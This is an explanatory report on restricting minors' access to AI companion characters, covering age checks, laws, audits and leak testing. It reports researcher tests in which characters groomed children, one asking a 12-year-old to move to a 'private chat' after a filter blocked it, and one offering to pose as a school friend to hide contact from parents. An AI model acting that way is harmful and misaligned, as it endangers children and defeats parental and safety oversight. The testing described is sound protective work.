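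Meta's settlement with American states and territories doesn't appear to require the removal of AI characters or prevent their return, since Meta's summary mentions no rule on them. On August 26, 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it had agreed with 52 attorneys general to pay about $18 billion over ten years, with nearly a third depending on what TikTok and YouTube do. If a court approves the agreement, under-18s will have a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and a block on most features between midnight and 6 a.m.

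Meta's agreement could still affect AI characters indirectly. Meta agreed to get better at finding teenagers who give an adult birthday, which would make any limit on characters more reliable. But the agreement exempts direct messages from the time limits so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. If Meta counted a chat with an AI character as a direct message, a teenager could reach the two-hour limit and keep talking to the character.

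### Ending open-ended chat

Character.AI imposed the broadest restriction by ending open-ended chat for minors. After announcing the change on October 29, 2025, it first limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks, according to Nolan. It also introduced a new age-checking system. The ban covered only open-ended chat, so teenagers would still be able to make videos, stories and streams with characters.

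The difference matters because a story can end. A teenager may enjoy directing a short scene between two pirates as much as chatting with one of them, but she can come to rely on a pirate who answers every message at any hour. If the danger lies in that continuing relationship, neither a better rating nor a perfect filter removes it. Character.AI gave a version of this concern as its reason for the change.

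Ending chat for minors also avoids having to decide whether a character such as a devoted friend is suitable for them. It doesn't fail when a character's definition is misleading or the character changes after twenty messages. The service only has to get the user's age right, but a mistake about age has larger consequences. If the service takes a 16-year-old for an adult, they can reach every character open to adults. An adult mistaken for a minor loses access to all of those characters.

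Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called the decision a "good first step", but objected that the company had not explained how it would check ages or protect privacy while doing so. She also feared the psychological effects of suddenly cutting off young people who depended on their characters. Finally, she pointed out that the features that made them dependent would still affect adults. This last objection applies to every limit in this section that covers only minors.

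Closing chat can also send users to a worse service. Suppose a service gives unsafe answers to 50% of risky questions, and a typical competitor does so 70% of the time. Suppose also that users who move ask as many risky questions as before, and the rest stop asking them. Closing chat then reduces the total number of unsafe answers only if fewer than 71% of users move (50 / 70). This matters for Character.AI, because 13 of the 16 services that Wei and colleagues tested did worse than it did. Meta cited the same concern when it argued that TikTok and YouTube should adopt its new limits, saying that restricted teenagers "simply move to another" app.

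Character.AI filed for bankruptcy less than a year after closing chat to minors. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and didn't single out the loss of teenage users. That loss can't have helped, but because the company was also dealing with lawsuits and regulators, its bankruptcy doesn't show that a companion service needs minors to survive.

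State attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company held data on more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. These are accounts on record, so the figure doesn't mean that 2.1 million minors were still chatting. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale of the data over children's privacy.

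The company announced two winning bids on December 2, 2026 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, offered more than $32 million for the platform, including its brand, apps and models. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

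The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That protects the minors the company has identified, but an account with a false adult birthday would presumably transfer to the new owner, along with its characters and chat history. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but the announcement doesn't mention whether it will keep open-ended chat closed to minors, so the industry's widest limit may depend on the new owner.

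### What different laws restrict

A company can't choose its limit freely where the law already forbids certain roles. Laws on companion chatbots differ in whether they regulate the role, the content or the user's access, and a simple case shows the difference. Suppose a 15-year-old has a boyfriend character who is affectionate but never says anything sexual or dangerous:

| Rules | What they mainly restrict | The affectionate boyfriend |
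| --- | --- | --- |
| China's measures | Roles, content and access | Forbidden |
| California's SB 243 | Content, with required warnings | Allowed, with reminders that he is AI |
| Australia's codes | Children's access to harmful content | Allowed if the service keeps such content from her |
| The EU AI Act's disclosure rule | Concealing that a chatbot is AI | Allowed if the service discloses it |

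SB 243, which California passed in 2025, requires companion services to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When a service knows that a user is a minor, it must remind her at least every three hours that she is talking to AI and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against producing sexually explicit images for her or telling her to engage in sexual conduct. These rules don't forbid a boyfriend character, so the law leaves the choice of characters to the company.

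Australia's codes on age-restricted material, which began to apply to AI companions in March 2026, protect children from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm, among other things. They can require a service to check ages before it makes such content available. A service could comply by closing its adult characters to minors, which would limit the characters they can reach. But it could also comply by filtering what every character says, in which case minors could still talk to a boyfriend character.

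The EU rule requires less. From August 2, 2026, companion and chatbot providers must disclose that their products aren't human, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. An "AI" label might correct a teenager's belief that a real person is writing to her, but it does little for one who loves a character she knows is a program.

Content rules are easier to check from a transcript than role rules, because an inspector can point to the forbidden sentence. To enforce China's role ban, an inspector may have to decide whether a "guardian spirit" who calls the user "my child" is a virtual relative. But a role rule covers harm that may not show in a transcript where every sentence is innocent. A country worried about minors forming intimate bonds with software therefore has a reason to regulate roles, even if the boundaries are harder to draw.

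### Choosing a limit for a new service

The right limit depends partly on how safe the service would be without its worst characters. If its model responds well to a suicidal user whatever role it plays, closing flagged characters may be enough for older teenagers. If the model fails in every role, the service should fix the model or close chat to minors. If the company objects to the kind of relationship a character offers, it should forbid that role for both its characters and its assistant.

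The limits would affect the four difficult characters from the previous section differently. Both a flagging system and a ban on romantic roles should exclude the vampire who courts the user. The strict teacher who checks homework would pass either of these limits, but removing all the company's characters would exclude him too. A ban on "harmful" characters might exclude the dictator who answers questions for a history class, although an approved list could include him after testing. The devoted best friend is the strongest argument for an approved list, which would make him unavailable until he passed testing.

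A service can also vary the limit by age. It could give under-14s an assistant that plays no companion roles, offer 14- and 15-year-olds a list of approved characters, and let older teenagers use everything except mature characters and romantic roles. China's consent rule already distinguishes between younger and older minors. But each additional boundary requires a more precise estimate of age, and a system that can tell a child from an adult may be unable to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

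The order in which a company opens and closes access to characters also matters. Character.AI let teenagers form attachments to its characters and later had to end those conversations within a month. A new service can start with a short approved list and add characters as they pass their tests. This will disappoint some teenagers who want more choice, but the service will less often have to remove a character that a teenager already loves.

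## How the restriction leaks and how to test for it

A persona gate relies on two records, one about the user and one about the character, and either can be wrong. Even when both are right, a suitable character may start behaving like an unsuitable one. A girl who is blocked from a boyfriend character may also ask a general assistant to play him, or look for him on another service. These are all leaks, because a restricted user still gets the persona or behaviour that the gate was meant to block. They leave different traces in a service's data, and some leave none.

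### Finding out how old a user is

The cheapest way to determine a user's age is to ask for a birthday. When Common Sense Media assessed Character.AI, before the company closed open-ended chat to minors, the service relied entirely on the ages users declared. According to Bot Mutiny, the company's records showed 2.1 million minors' accounts, just under 10% of its American total, but this count included only accounts with a declared age under 18. State attorneys general think the company probably misclassified many other minors as adults. If minors held 20% of the American accounts, another 2.2 million of their accounts would have been in the adult group, slightly more than the company had identified.

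False birthdays leave only weak evidence. A service might see an unusual number of users who are exactly 18, users who try again with an earlier birth year after it rejects them, or new "adult" accounts on devices where a minor's account has just become inactive. These signs don't prove that any one user is a minor, since adults also enter careless dates, but a sudden rise in them after a new restriction suggests that minors are getting past it.

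Age prediction estimates a user's age from behaviour, such as the subjects they discuss. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, reports that Anthropic requires every user to register, analyses their activity for signs that they are under 18, and disables the accounts of those it identifies. But a boy who opens an account and immediately starts talking to a vampire character has given the service very little evidence of his age.

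Services can also estimate age from a scan of the user's face, or check a credit card or identity document. An identity document is the strongest evidence, but it proves only its owner's age, and someone else may be using the account.

Koh compares the companies' methods without giving error rates, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and 30% of the minors give an adult birthday. Age prediction flags 80% of those minors and 5% of the adults. Anyone it flags can then show a document. Of the flagged adults, 90% do so, and 5% of the flagged minors get through with someone else's document.

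| Age checks in use | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared birthday | 30,000 | 0 |
| Birthday and age prediction | 6,000 | 45,000 |
| Birthday, prediction and document check | 7,200 | 4,500 |

Age prediction wrongly flags only one adult in 20, yet nearly two thirds of the users it flags as minors are adults. The document check lets 1,200 minors back in, but without it ten times as many adults would lose access to their characters.

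A single accuracy figure can obscure how error rates differ by age. Suppose a face scan's estimates follow a bell curve around the user's true age, with a standard deviation of two years. If the service admits anyone whose estimated age is at least 18, it will admit 31% of 17-year-olds but fewer than 1% of 13-year-olds. Raising the minimum estimate to 21 would admit only about 2% of 17-year-olds but send 84% of 19-year-olds to the document check. A service buying such a system should therefore ask for its error rates at each year of age.

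### Where the age check doesn't reach

An age check restricts access only where a service runs it. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) describes tests of xAI's chatbot, run between November 2025 and January 2026 with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. The mobile app asked for an age, but the website didn't, and the website gave everyone access to companions designed for erotic role-play. Grok also failed to treat users as teenagers when they talked about their classes or said they were underage.

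Google's role rules for young people have a similar gap because, as Koh points out, people can use Gemini without an account. Since April 2026, Singapore has required app stores to stop under-18s from downloading unsuitable apps, but this presumably doesn't stop them from opening the same services in a browser.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors has the same weakness, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), a complaint filed in January, the state alleges that children could still reach the chats by giving a false birthdate, although the company said it had introduced age assurance. It also alleges that Stories, a feature still open to minors, let them set up romantic and violent scenarios between characters.

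Forty attorneys general took a similar view in October. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) calls Character.AI's limits incomplete and possible to get around. The coalition wants any buyer of the company to use age checks that don't rely only on the birthdays users enter.

A service can look for this kind of leak by listing every route to a character, such as the app, website, voice mode, direct links and story features, and comparing how often minors reach closed characters through each. If the app records no such visits and the website records thousands, the website's check is probably at fault. But a route where users are never asked their age will record no minors even if they use it, so someone also has to test that route directly.

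### Adults who need protection

Even a perfect age check would not restrict access for vulnerable adults, such as a suicidal 40-year-old. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) tested therapy characters and found that their safeguards weakened as conversations went on. Two of them eventually supported the user's plan to come off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision and gave the user a personal schedule for doing so. One encouraged the user to follow its advice over the doctor's.

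Signs of this leak appear in users' conversations and in changes to their habits. A woman may mention that she has stopped taking her medication, or start spending most of the night talking to one character. To estimate how often the leak happens, a service could have trained reviewers read a random sample of adults' conversations and identify users who seem to be in crisis, then count how many of them were talking to characters it blocks for users it knows are vulnerable.

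Zhang Renwen, a communication scholar whom Koh quotes, proposes applying youth safety filters to everyone by default. A gate could work the same way, keeping mature characters closed until an adult asks for them. This would protect some vulnerable adults whom no check would identify, but an adult in a crisis could still ask for access.

### A test with five invented children

Researchers can test for leaks by posing as children. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers from the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, working with another group, Heat Initiative, opened Character.AI accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. They registered the 12-year-old as 13 because she was too young for an account. For each child, they chose ten characters that suited the child's interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions.

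The researchers talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes and revealed the child's age within the first five. They then went back to the 26 characters that offered ideas of their own and asked questions, for another 30 to 60 minutes each. That makes at least 76 conversations, and the whole test took about 50 hours. The researchers counted 669 harmful replies, or one every four and a half minutes:

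| Kind of harm | Harmful replies |
| --- | --- |
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

All five accounts were registered as belonging to minors, so these characters had passed whatever limit Character.AI then placed on teenagers' choices. One that opened for a 14-year-old was called "Enticed Stepsister", and the name alone would have given a reviewer reason to block it.

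Another character, "Sea Artist", had a harmless name. He called himself Kai, gave his age as 21 and courted a user who had told him she was 12. When the service's filter blocked one of his messages, he continued courting her and urged her to move to a "private chat", although the conversation was already private.

All the grooming came from characters with adult personas, so a rule that completely prevented adult characters from courting minors would have removed up to 44% of the harmful replies. Blocking only the characters written as lovers might not have achieved this, because the Doctor from the television series *Doctor Who*, who was not written as a lover, invented a past romance with a 14-year-old and began a sexual scene.

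These results show that the leaks were serious, but not how common they were. The researchers chose the characters by hand and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. They also counted replies instead of conversations, so a few very bad conversations could account for much of the total. They defined harm broadly, including excessive praise and failing to challenge a stereotype. Because they published the transcripts, someone with a narrower definition could count the harmful replies again.

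### Characters that come back under another name

ParentsTogether Action's researchers also published their own character, which was available to other users immediately, with no sign of a safety review. On a service like that, anyone can replace a closed character within minutes.

After characters based on Adolf Hitler and Saddam Hussein came to light on Character.AI in 2023, the company removed them, but Common Sense Media's reviewers easily found others like them.

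Software can compare each new character's definition with those of closed characters, which will catch a copy that has only a new name. It may miss a copy that the creator has rewritten, but reviewers can also check where the closed character's users go next. Suppose 500 minors regularly talked to a character before it closed, and in the following week 60 of them open the same three-day-old character. In a catalogue of a million characters, that is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and a reviewer should look at the new character that day.

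A character that was misrated when it first appeared won't show up in either comparison, so the service still needs complaints and random checks of its open characters to find it.

### Permitted characters that behave like forbidden ones

xAI allows users who say they are under 18 only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. This is about the shortest allow-list possible, and it still leaked. Common Sense Media found that in long conversations Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions, with explicit sexual content, even in Kids Mode. The app's adult version also has a "Bad Rudi", but the testers didn't need to open him to get adult content.

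Common Sense Media doesn't explain why this happened. Perhaps the companions share a model, and the text that kept Good Rudi in his role lost influence as the chat grew. The same thing happened to the characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment. The fault could also be in the app's software. Either way, approving a character after a short test wouldn't have been enough.

The restriction can also leak when a character says nothing explicit. ParentsTogether Action's researchers, writing on behalf of Amir, aged 14, asked a character called "Your Homework Helper" for help with an essay. The character eventually agreed to text him at dinner time on weekdays and to pretend to be a school friend so that his parents wouldn't worry. It had become a secret companion, though it still refused to buy him alcohol.

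Common Sense Media found that switching to voice mode on Character.AI removed the teen safeguards for some testers. A character that passes every written test may therefore need to be tested in voice mode too.

To find these leaks, a service can have a model judge a random sample of minors' conversations with open characters, then plot the share of bad replies against the number of messages so far. If the share is high from the first message, the service has probably misrated some characters. If it starts low and climbs after a hundred messages, the characters' behavior is changing during the conversation, and rereading their definitions won't help.

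### Personas that users write themselves

Users can get around the restriction by describing a blocked character in an ordinary chat, and the logs won't show that character being used. Role-play requests can also make a model less likely to refuse, so the service has to test ordinary chats separately from the characters in its catalogue.

The most useful figure is the share of forbidden role requests from minors that the model accepts. Suppose minors ask a general assistant to be their girlfriend 10,000 times a day and it refuses 97% of the time. It still accepts 300 requests a day. The operator also needs to estimate how many requests its classifier misses, which it can do by having people read a sample of the conversations that the classifier passed.

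A minor on a character service may create a private character that no one else uses. Staff reviews of popular characters will miss it because it has only one user. The service can list all characters whose only user is a minor and rate them before they open, or it can stop minors from creating characters.

### Users who go elsewhere

When a teenager stops using a service, its operator can tell only that her account is inactive, not whether she has moved to a worse app or stopped using chatbots. Koh predicts that without consistent age checks users will move to the least restricted chatbot, but gives no figures. Chinese chatbot companies reported an influx of users after ByteDance and Alibaba closed their companions, which suggests that at least some people do move.

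A company that counts every inactive account as a success will overestimate how well its restriction works. It could survey former users, with parental consent for the younger ones, and ask what they use now. Those who reply may differ from those who don't, but a rough answer is better than assuming that everyone stopped using AI characters.

### Designing an audit

Before testing, the auditor should write down what counts as a leak. For example, an access leak could be a restricted account opening a character on the closed list. A behaviour leak could be an open character or an assistant flirting with the user, claiming to be a real person or asking the user to keep the relationship secret. The auditor should also record whether the user or the character started the behaviour, because flirting with a child who asked about fractions is a different fault from agreeing to flirt when asked.

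The definition has to stay the same throughout the audit and in later audits. If the auditor decides halfway through that cuddling counts, the leak rate may rise even though the characters haven't changed.

The test accounts should differ in age and behaviour:

| Test account | What it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Declared ages of 13, 15 and 17 | Whether the gate works for each age group |
| Declared adult who behaves like a 14-year-old | Whether age prediction notices |
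| Declared adult who seems to be in a crisis | Whether the service notices vulnerability |
| Ordinary adult | What an unrestricted user can reach |

The ordinary adult's account provides a baseline. The gate has some effect if the 15-year-old's account can open 2 of 50 closed characters and the adult's can open 48, but none if both can open 48.

Some of the test accounts should have weeks of history. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that testers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute received ChatGPT's alerts to parents only for older accounts with a record of sensitive conversations. On new accounts, they could discuss suicide or eating disorders for up to an hour without triggering an alert. An audit would need both kinds of account to find that the alerts sometimes worked but could fail during the first hour.

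The auditor then draws characters at random, with each character's chance of selection in a draw equal to its share of minors' chats. In the earlier example, the 10,000 most popular characters out of a million received 70% of minors' chats. About 210 of 300 draws would come from that group, compared with about three if every character had the same chance. An outside auditor without access to the logs can use public interaction counts, but these include adults' chats.

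A sample weighted by usage shows how often minors encounter a leak, but it includes few of the characters that hardly anyone uses. The auditor should add a smaller unweighted sample and report its results separately.

An auditor should test each character in sessions of different lengths, since Good Rudi and the therapy characters both got worse over time. At least some sessions should run to hundreds of messages, and others should use voice. The simulated user should begin with ordinary subjects in some sessions and ask for a forbidden role in others. The auditor shouldn't average the results of these two kinds of session together without knowing how often real minors make such requests.

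A single attempt can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Brinsa describes an October 2026 test by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, which put 30 questions about eating disorders, drugs and suicide to each of four ChatGPT accounts set to age 13. The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. When they continued the 71 safe conversations for up to 20 minutes each, the total rose to 98, so half of the failures appeared only because the testers persisted. The questions were deliberately difficult and tested content, not a persona gate. OpenAI also objected that the group doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products.

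A model can do the first round of judging, but people need to check what it flags. If 1% of 300 sessions leak and the model wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will report about 15 false leaks alongside the three real ones. People should also read some of the sessions the model passed, ideally without knowing its verdict.

### What a clean result means

Suppose 300 sessions produce no leaks. If the true leak rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean sessions:

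highest plausible leak rate ≈ 3 / n

The auditor needs about 3,000 sessions without a leak to show that the leak rate is below 0.1%. If six of 300 sessions leaked, the estimated rate would be 2%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

A rate of 1% may sound acceptable, but a teenager who uses the service every day will have 100 sessions in little over three months. Her chance of at least one leak is then:

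1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At a leak rate of 0.1% per session, it would be about 10%. On a service where minors have a million sessions a day, a leak rate of 1% means 10,000 leaks a day. The audit that found no leaks in 300 sessions would not have ruled out that rate.

Both calculations assume that leaks are independent and that every session carries the same small risk. Real leaks probably cluster in certain characters. If so, a girl who only talks to a safe tutor may never see one, while a boy who talks to a misrated boyfriend character sees one every night. The service should therefore report the leak rates of its worst characters as well as the average.

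Clustering also affects how the auditor should allocate 300 sessions. Suppose 1% of chats are with characters that always leak, and the other characters never do. If the auditor draws 30 characters and tests each one ten times, the auditor has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of missing every bad character. With 300 separate draws and one session each, the chance falls to 5%. It makes sense to test many characters once, then retest any that looked doubtful, because the same character can give a different answer on another day.

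The service should repeat the audit whenever it changes its model, its age check or its rules for characters, and at regular intervals in between. Each repeat should include some of the old sessions, for comparison, and some new ones, because the developers may have fixed only the leaks they knew about. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a leak rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, the auditor needs about 1,140 sessions in each audit. With only 300, the auditor might miss the change.

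## What the restriction costs the people it covers

When a service closes a character to a 15-year-old, she may lose a story she was halfway through writing, a way to practise a difficult conversation, something that calms her before exams, or a companion she loves. She can start a new story with another character, but she may not be able to replace the companion. A persona gate can therefore take away something a user values even when it closes the right characters to the right people.

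### What young people do with characters

Blake and colleagues spent eight months observing Character.AI's official Discord to see what teenagers do with characters when no adult has set the task. Besides users' introductions, Blake and colleagues analysed 148 posts in which under-18s described their characters, complained or asked for new features. They identified seven types of character:

| Type | What it offers | Example |
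| --- | --- | --- |
| Soother | Reassurance | A "moving therapist" |
| Narrator | A story with a whole cast | A troupe of travelling actors |
| Trickster | Absurd or forbidden jokes | A mafia boss |
| Icon | A celebrity or a figure from a film or game | Eminem |
| Dark Soul | Sad, angry or morally complicated stories | A grumpy neighbour |
| Proxy | A stand-in for someone the user knows | An annoying younger sister |
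| Mirror | A version of the user | A clone with "glass super powers" |

Of the 2,110 forum members who gave an age under 18, 59% said they had created at least one character. One teenager invented a half-blood cursed spirit whose plot filled three books. The young users mostly moved between many characters as their interests changed. Losing one character might therefore matter little to them, but a short list of approved characters would end much of what they do.

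What users lose also depends on which characters a service blocks. A ban on cruel or violent characters would remove many Tricksters and Dark Souls. One 15-year-old's favourite was Alice the Bully, whom the user found through a video in which someone bullies her back. A ban on virtual relatives, like China's, would remove the family characters that a 14-year-old preferred because of problems at home. These users might lose less from a ban on romance, since several complained that characters kept starting unwanted romances, even when the user was playing the character's sibling.

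That last point is somewhat uncertain. The forum members hardly mentioned boyfriend or girlfriend characters, although most of the popular characters in Kieserman and colleagues' study set up an intimate relationship. The members may have been too embarrassed to bring them up. Some teenagers also said the characters had improved their writing, but the researchers could not measure this.

### Comfort and dependence

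Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, looked for signs that teenagers rely too much on companions and also found benefits. They filtered 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities by keyword, then used a language model to pick out those that a 13- to 17-year-old had probably written. The model then extracted quotations, and the researchers kept the 17,053, from 3,930 posts, that matched the original text word for word. Software grouped similar quotations, and two of the researchers reviewed the groups and settled on 53 topics.

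One user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then told a crush how they felt. Others wanted support from one when parents were unavailable, friends didn't know what to say and professional help was hard to arrange.

The same availability caused trouble. One user was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another kept choosing the chatbot over revising for exams. A third knew the chatbot wasn't real but felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another woke up to find the site down and had a panic attack. That reaction is a good reason to help the user depend less on the service, but it also suggests that a sudden ban might cause similar panic.

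Users who wrote about age restrictions often accepted the need for some protection. One recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. Another said an app had helped them manage their mental health until it shut them out for being a minor. They wanted time to adjust and an alternative. One user stopped using a service that asked for a face scan, for fear that hackers might expose them.

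Users also couldn't reliably protect themselves by telling a character their age. During a role-play, one user said they were underage, and the character continued with sexual language and unwanted touching. A broad restriction can therefore take a helpful character away from a teenager without protecting them from a harmful one that is still available.

Namvarpour and colleagues can't say how common any of this is. They didn't verify anyone's age, and both their keyword search and their instructions to the model favoured posts about dependence and distress. Even so, 1,553 posts fell under the theme of constant availability and comfort, not far below the 1,730 about guilt, lost time and other harms of dependence. Many posts fell under both.

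### When Replika changed its companions

An older case shows what can happen when a company takes a persona away from adults attached to it. About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks but also removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide, without warning.

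Companions that used to flirt back began replying "let's change the subject". Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a user named Butterworth, whose companion Lily Rose started rebuffing him after three years together. They were "married" in the app. In late March, the company let people who had joined before February return to their old companions.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the removal with 9,721 from the weeks after it. The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. It did not rise like this in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update, so the removal probably caused the increase. Posts containing mental-health terms rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%), but searching for terms is a crude measure. When the researchers read 100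 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly described a mental-health struggle, although 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika.

The researchers then tested whether undoing a change would help. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn their original companion, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the old version |
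| --- | --- | --- |
| The companion becomes cold and distant | 51 | 39 |
| The companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |

The option to return reduced the sense of loss but didn't remove it. When nothing had changed, the same option slightly increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. These users only imagined the loss, so real reactions may differ. A service that closes a romantic character to a 14-year-old can't offer to bring it back, so it has to reduce her distress in other ways.

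### What later cases have added

De Freitas and colleagues later compared Replika's change with OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025, which initially removed an older model that many ChatGPT users loved. The comparison used 54,861 posts and seven surveys of 1,452 people, according to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that users objected to both changes, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often described losing the companion completely. On both services, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health.

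In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases in which a company changed or ended people's relationships with an AI companion. For 19 of them, they measured the language in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after, using three unrelated communities to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes, and the language of grief became more intense.

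Several of these reactions were worse when the change removed something the relationship depended on, or when the company gave users no practical support. The measurements cover only two weeks and describe how communities wrote, not whether individuals became ill. If a change left the companion accessible, the researchers included it only when users had visibly objected, so restrictions of this kind that drew little objection are missing.

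Restricting a character's role can be as disruptive as closing the character. Do and colleagues examined five cases in which a company left the service open but narrowed what people could say or role-play, including Character.AI's limits on romance for teenagers. In all five, they judged that users had lost something their relationship depended on. A girl whose boyfriend character will now only discuss homework may feel that he has left her.

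Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors also caused distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analyses posts from five companion communities, calls the ban "a much-needed intervention" but notes that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". In China, some people described an "emotional void" after the July rules took effect, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Even a justified restriction can hurt people, so a company needs to plan for that harm.

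### The case against blanket restrictions

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, opposes banning minors from chatbots and checking every user's age. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that recent child suicides show a need for regulation, but argues that bans cut children off from useful tools instead of addressing particular dangers. Ambrose also argues that universal age checks inconvenience adults and make companies collect more personal information. With nearly 100 state bills on chatbots, companies could face a confusing mix of rules.

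Ambrose's main alternative is a "child flag" that a parent would set once on a phone or computer. The device would then tell apps and websites that the user is underage. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content. Ambrose also wants better parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide and voluntary industry standards.

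A flag of this kind could work well with a persona gate, because a service could block flagged users from mature characters without asking everyone for a document. But the flag is optional. Some of the teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study turned to chatbots because their parents were unavailable, and those parents may be the least likely to set a flag or adjust the controls.

Child-safety advocates object to leaving so much to parents and companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for replacing voluntary commitments with a legal duty of care, which generally means an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. ParentsTogether Action's test supports their case. Character.AI already knew that all five test accounts belonged to minors, so a child flag would have given it no new information, and its characters still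 produced hundreds of harmful replies.

The two sides are closer than they may seem, since a duty of care doesn't have to involve a ban. A company might meet it by closing off certain roles and making its model safer. Ambrose is persuasive about the drawbacks of broad bans, but less persuasive in advising policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", because most of the harm on Character.AI in Juneja and Lomidze's test came from characters agreeing with vulnerable users.

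### How to withdraw a character

A service should immediately block minors from any character that makes sexual advances to children, because a month's notice would let the advances continue for another month. It can also immediately block minors from mature characters they have never used, because they have no relationship to lose. A slower ending makes sense for users who are attached to a character that isn't an immediate danger, such as a devoted friend who takes up too much of their time.

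Those users should know what will close, when and why. In one experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people who were warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss, especially if they were strongly attached. Yet companies gave adequate advance information in only 10 of the 30 cases. Notice alone isn't enough. The company behind the companion app Soulmate announced the shutdown about a week ahead but gave no practical help, and users often described the loss as a death.

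During the notice period, the service could shorten daily chats in steps and offer a final conversation. It is unclear whether this works better than ending access on a single date. The service should at least test the farewell, because some of the characters in Namvarpour and colleagues' study acted upset when a user planned to be away. A character that begs a lonely boy not to go would make the ending worse. If the character can't say goodbye calmly, a plain message from the company is safer.

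Users may want to keep their chats. Inflection, the company behind the assistant Pi, provided an export tool for this. But an export can also help a teenager rebuild the character on a less careful service, and many Soulmate users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. A service could reduce this risk by exporting the conversation as a readable document without another creator's character definition. It should still return anything the user wrote, so that a teenager who invented a character doesn't lose the work.

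Exports also need privacy protections. A chat may reveal that a girl is questioning her gender, so the service shouldn't automatically email it to her parents. She should also be able to delete the service's copy. Brinsa reports that an early bidder for Character.AI offered $10 million for a package that included users' chat histories and wanted to transfer the histories without asking users again.

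When Replika's users were in distress, volunteer moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. A company should prepare similar help before it cuts off access to any character, but a crisis number alone won't do much for a boy who used a character to get through exam nerves. He may need a school counsellor, a youth text line or help planning what to say to a parent. Blake and colleagues found that Character.AI's users had mixed reactions to generic helpline numbers. They recommend designing these referrals with young people.

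Finally, a service will wrongly block some people and characters. An adult whom the age check mistakes for a minor should have more than one way to prove their age, because some people will refuse a face scan. The service should keep their characters and chats during the appeal, so that they can return to the same companion if it succeeds. Creators need a separate appeal to a human reviewer, who can read the character's full definition and test the character. Users should also be able to request this review, because pupils may still rely on a harmless maths teacher character whose creator has left the service.

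## Filtering what is said, and combining the two safeguards

A service that blocks a 14-year-old from its mature characters still has to control what the other characters say to her. An output filter does this, and it may be her only protection when a character has the wrong rating. How well it protects her depends on how much of the conversation it reads and whether the harm is visible in the text.

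### How a filter decides

Most modern filters are language models that classify text. Before showing a character's reply, the service sends the filter some of the conversation and gets back a label or a score. With a typical prompt from *AICompanionBench*, a model labels a conversation safe or unsafe, chooses one of nine categories, such as control or manipulation, and gives a score from 1 (extremely safe) to 7 (extremely unsafe).

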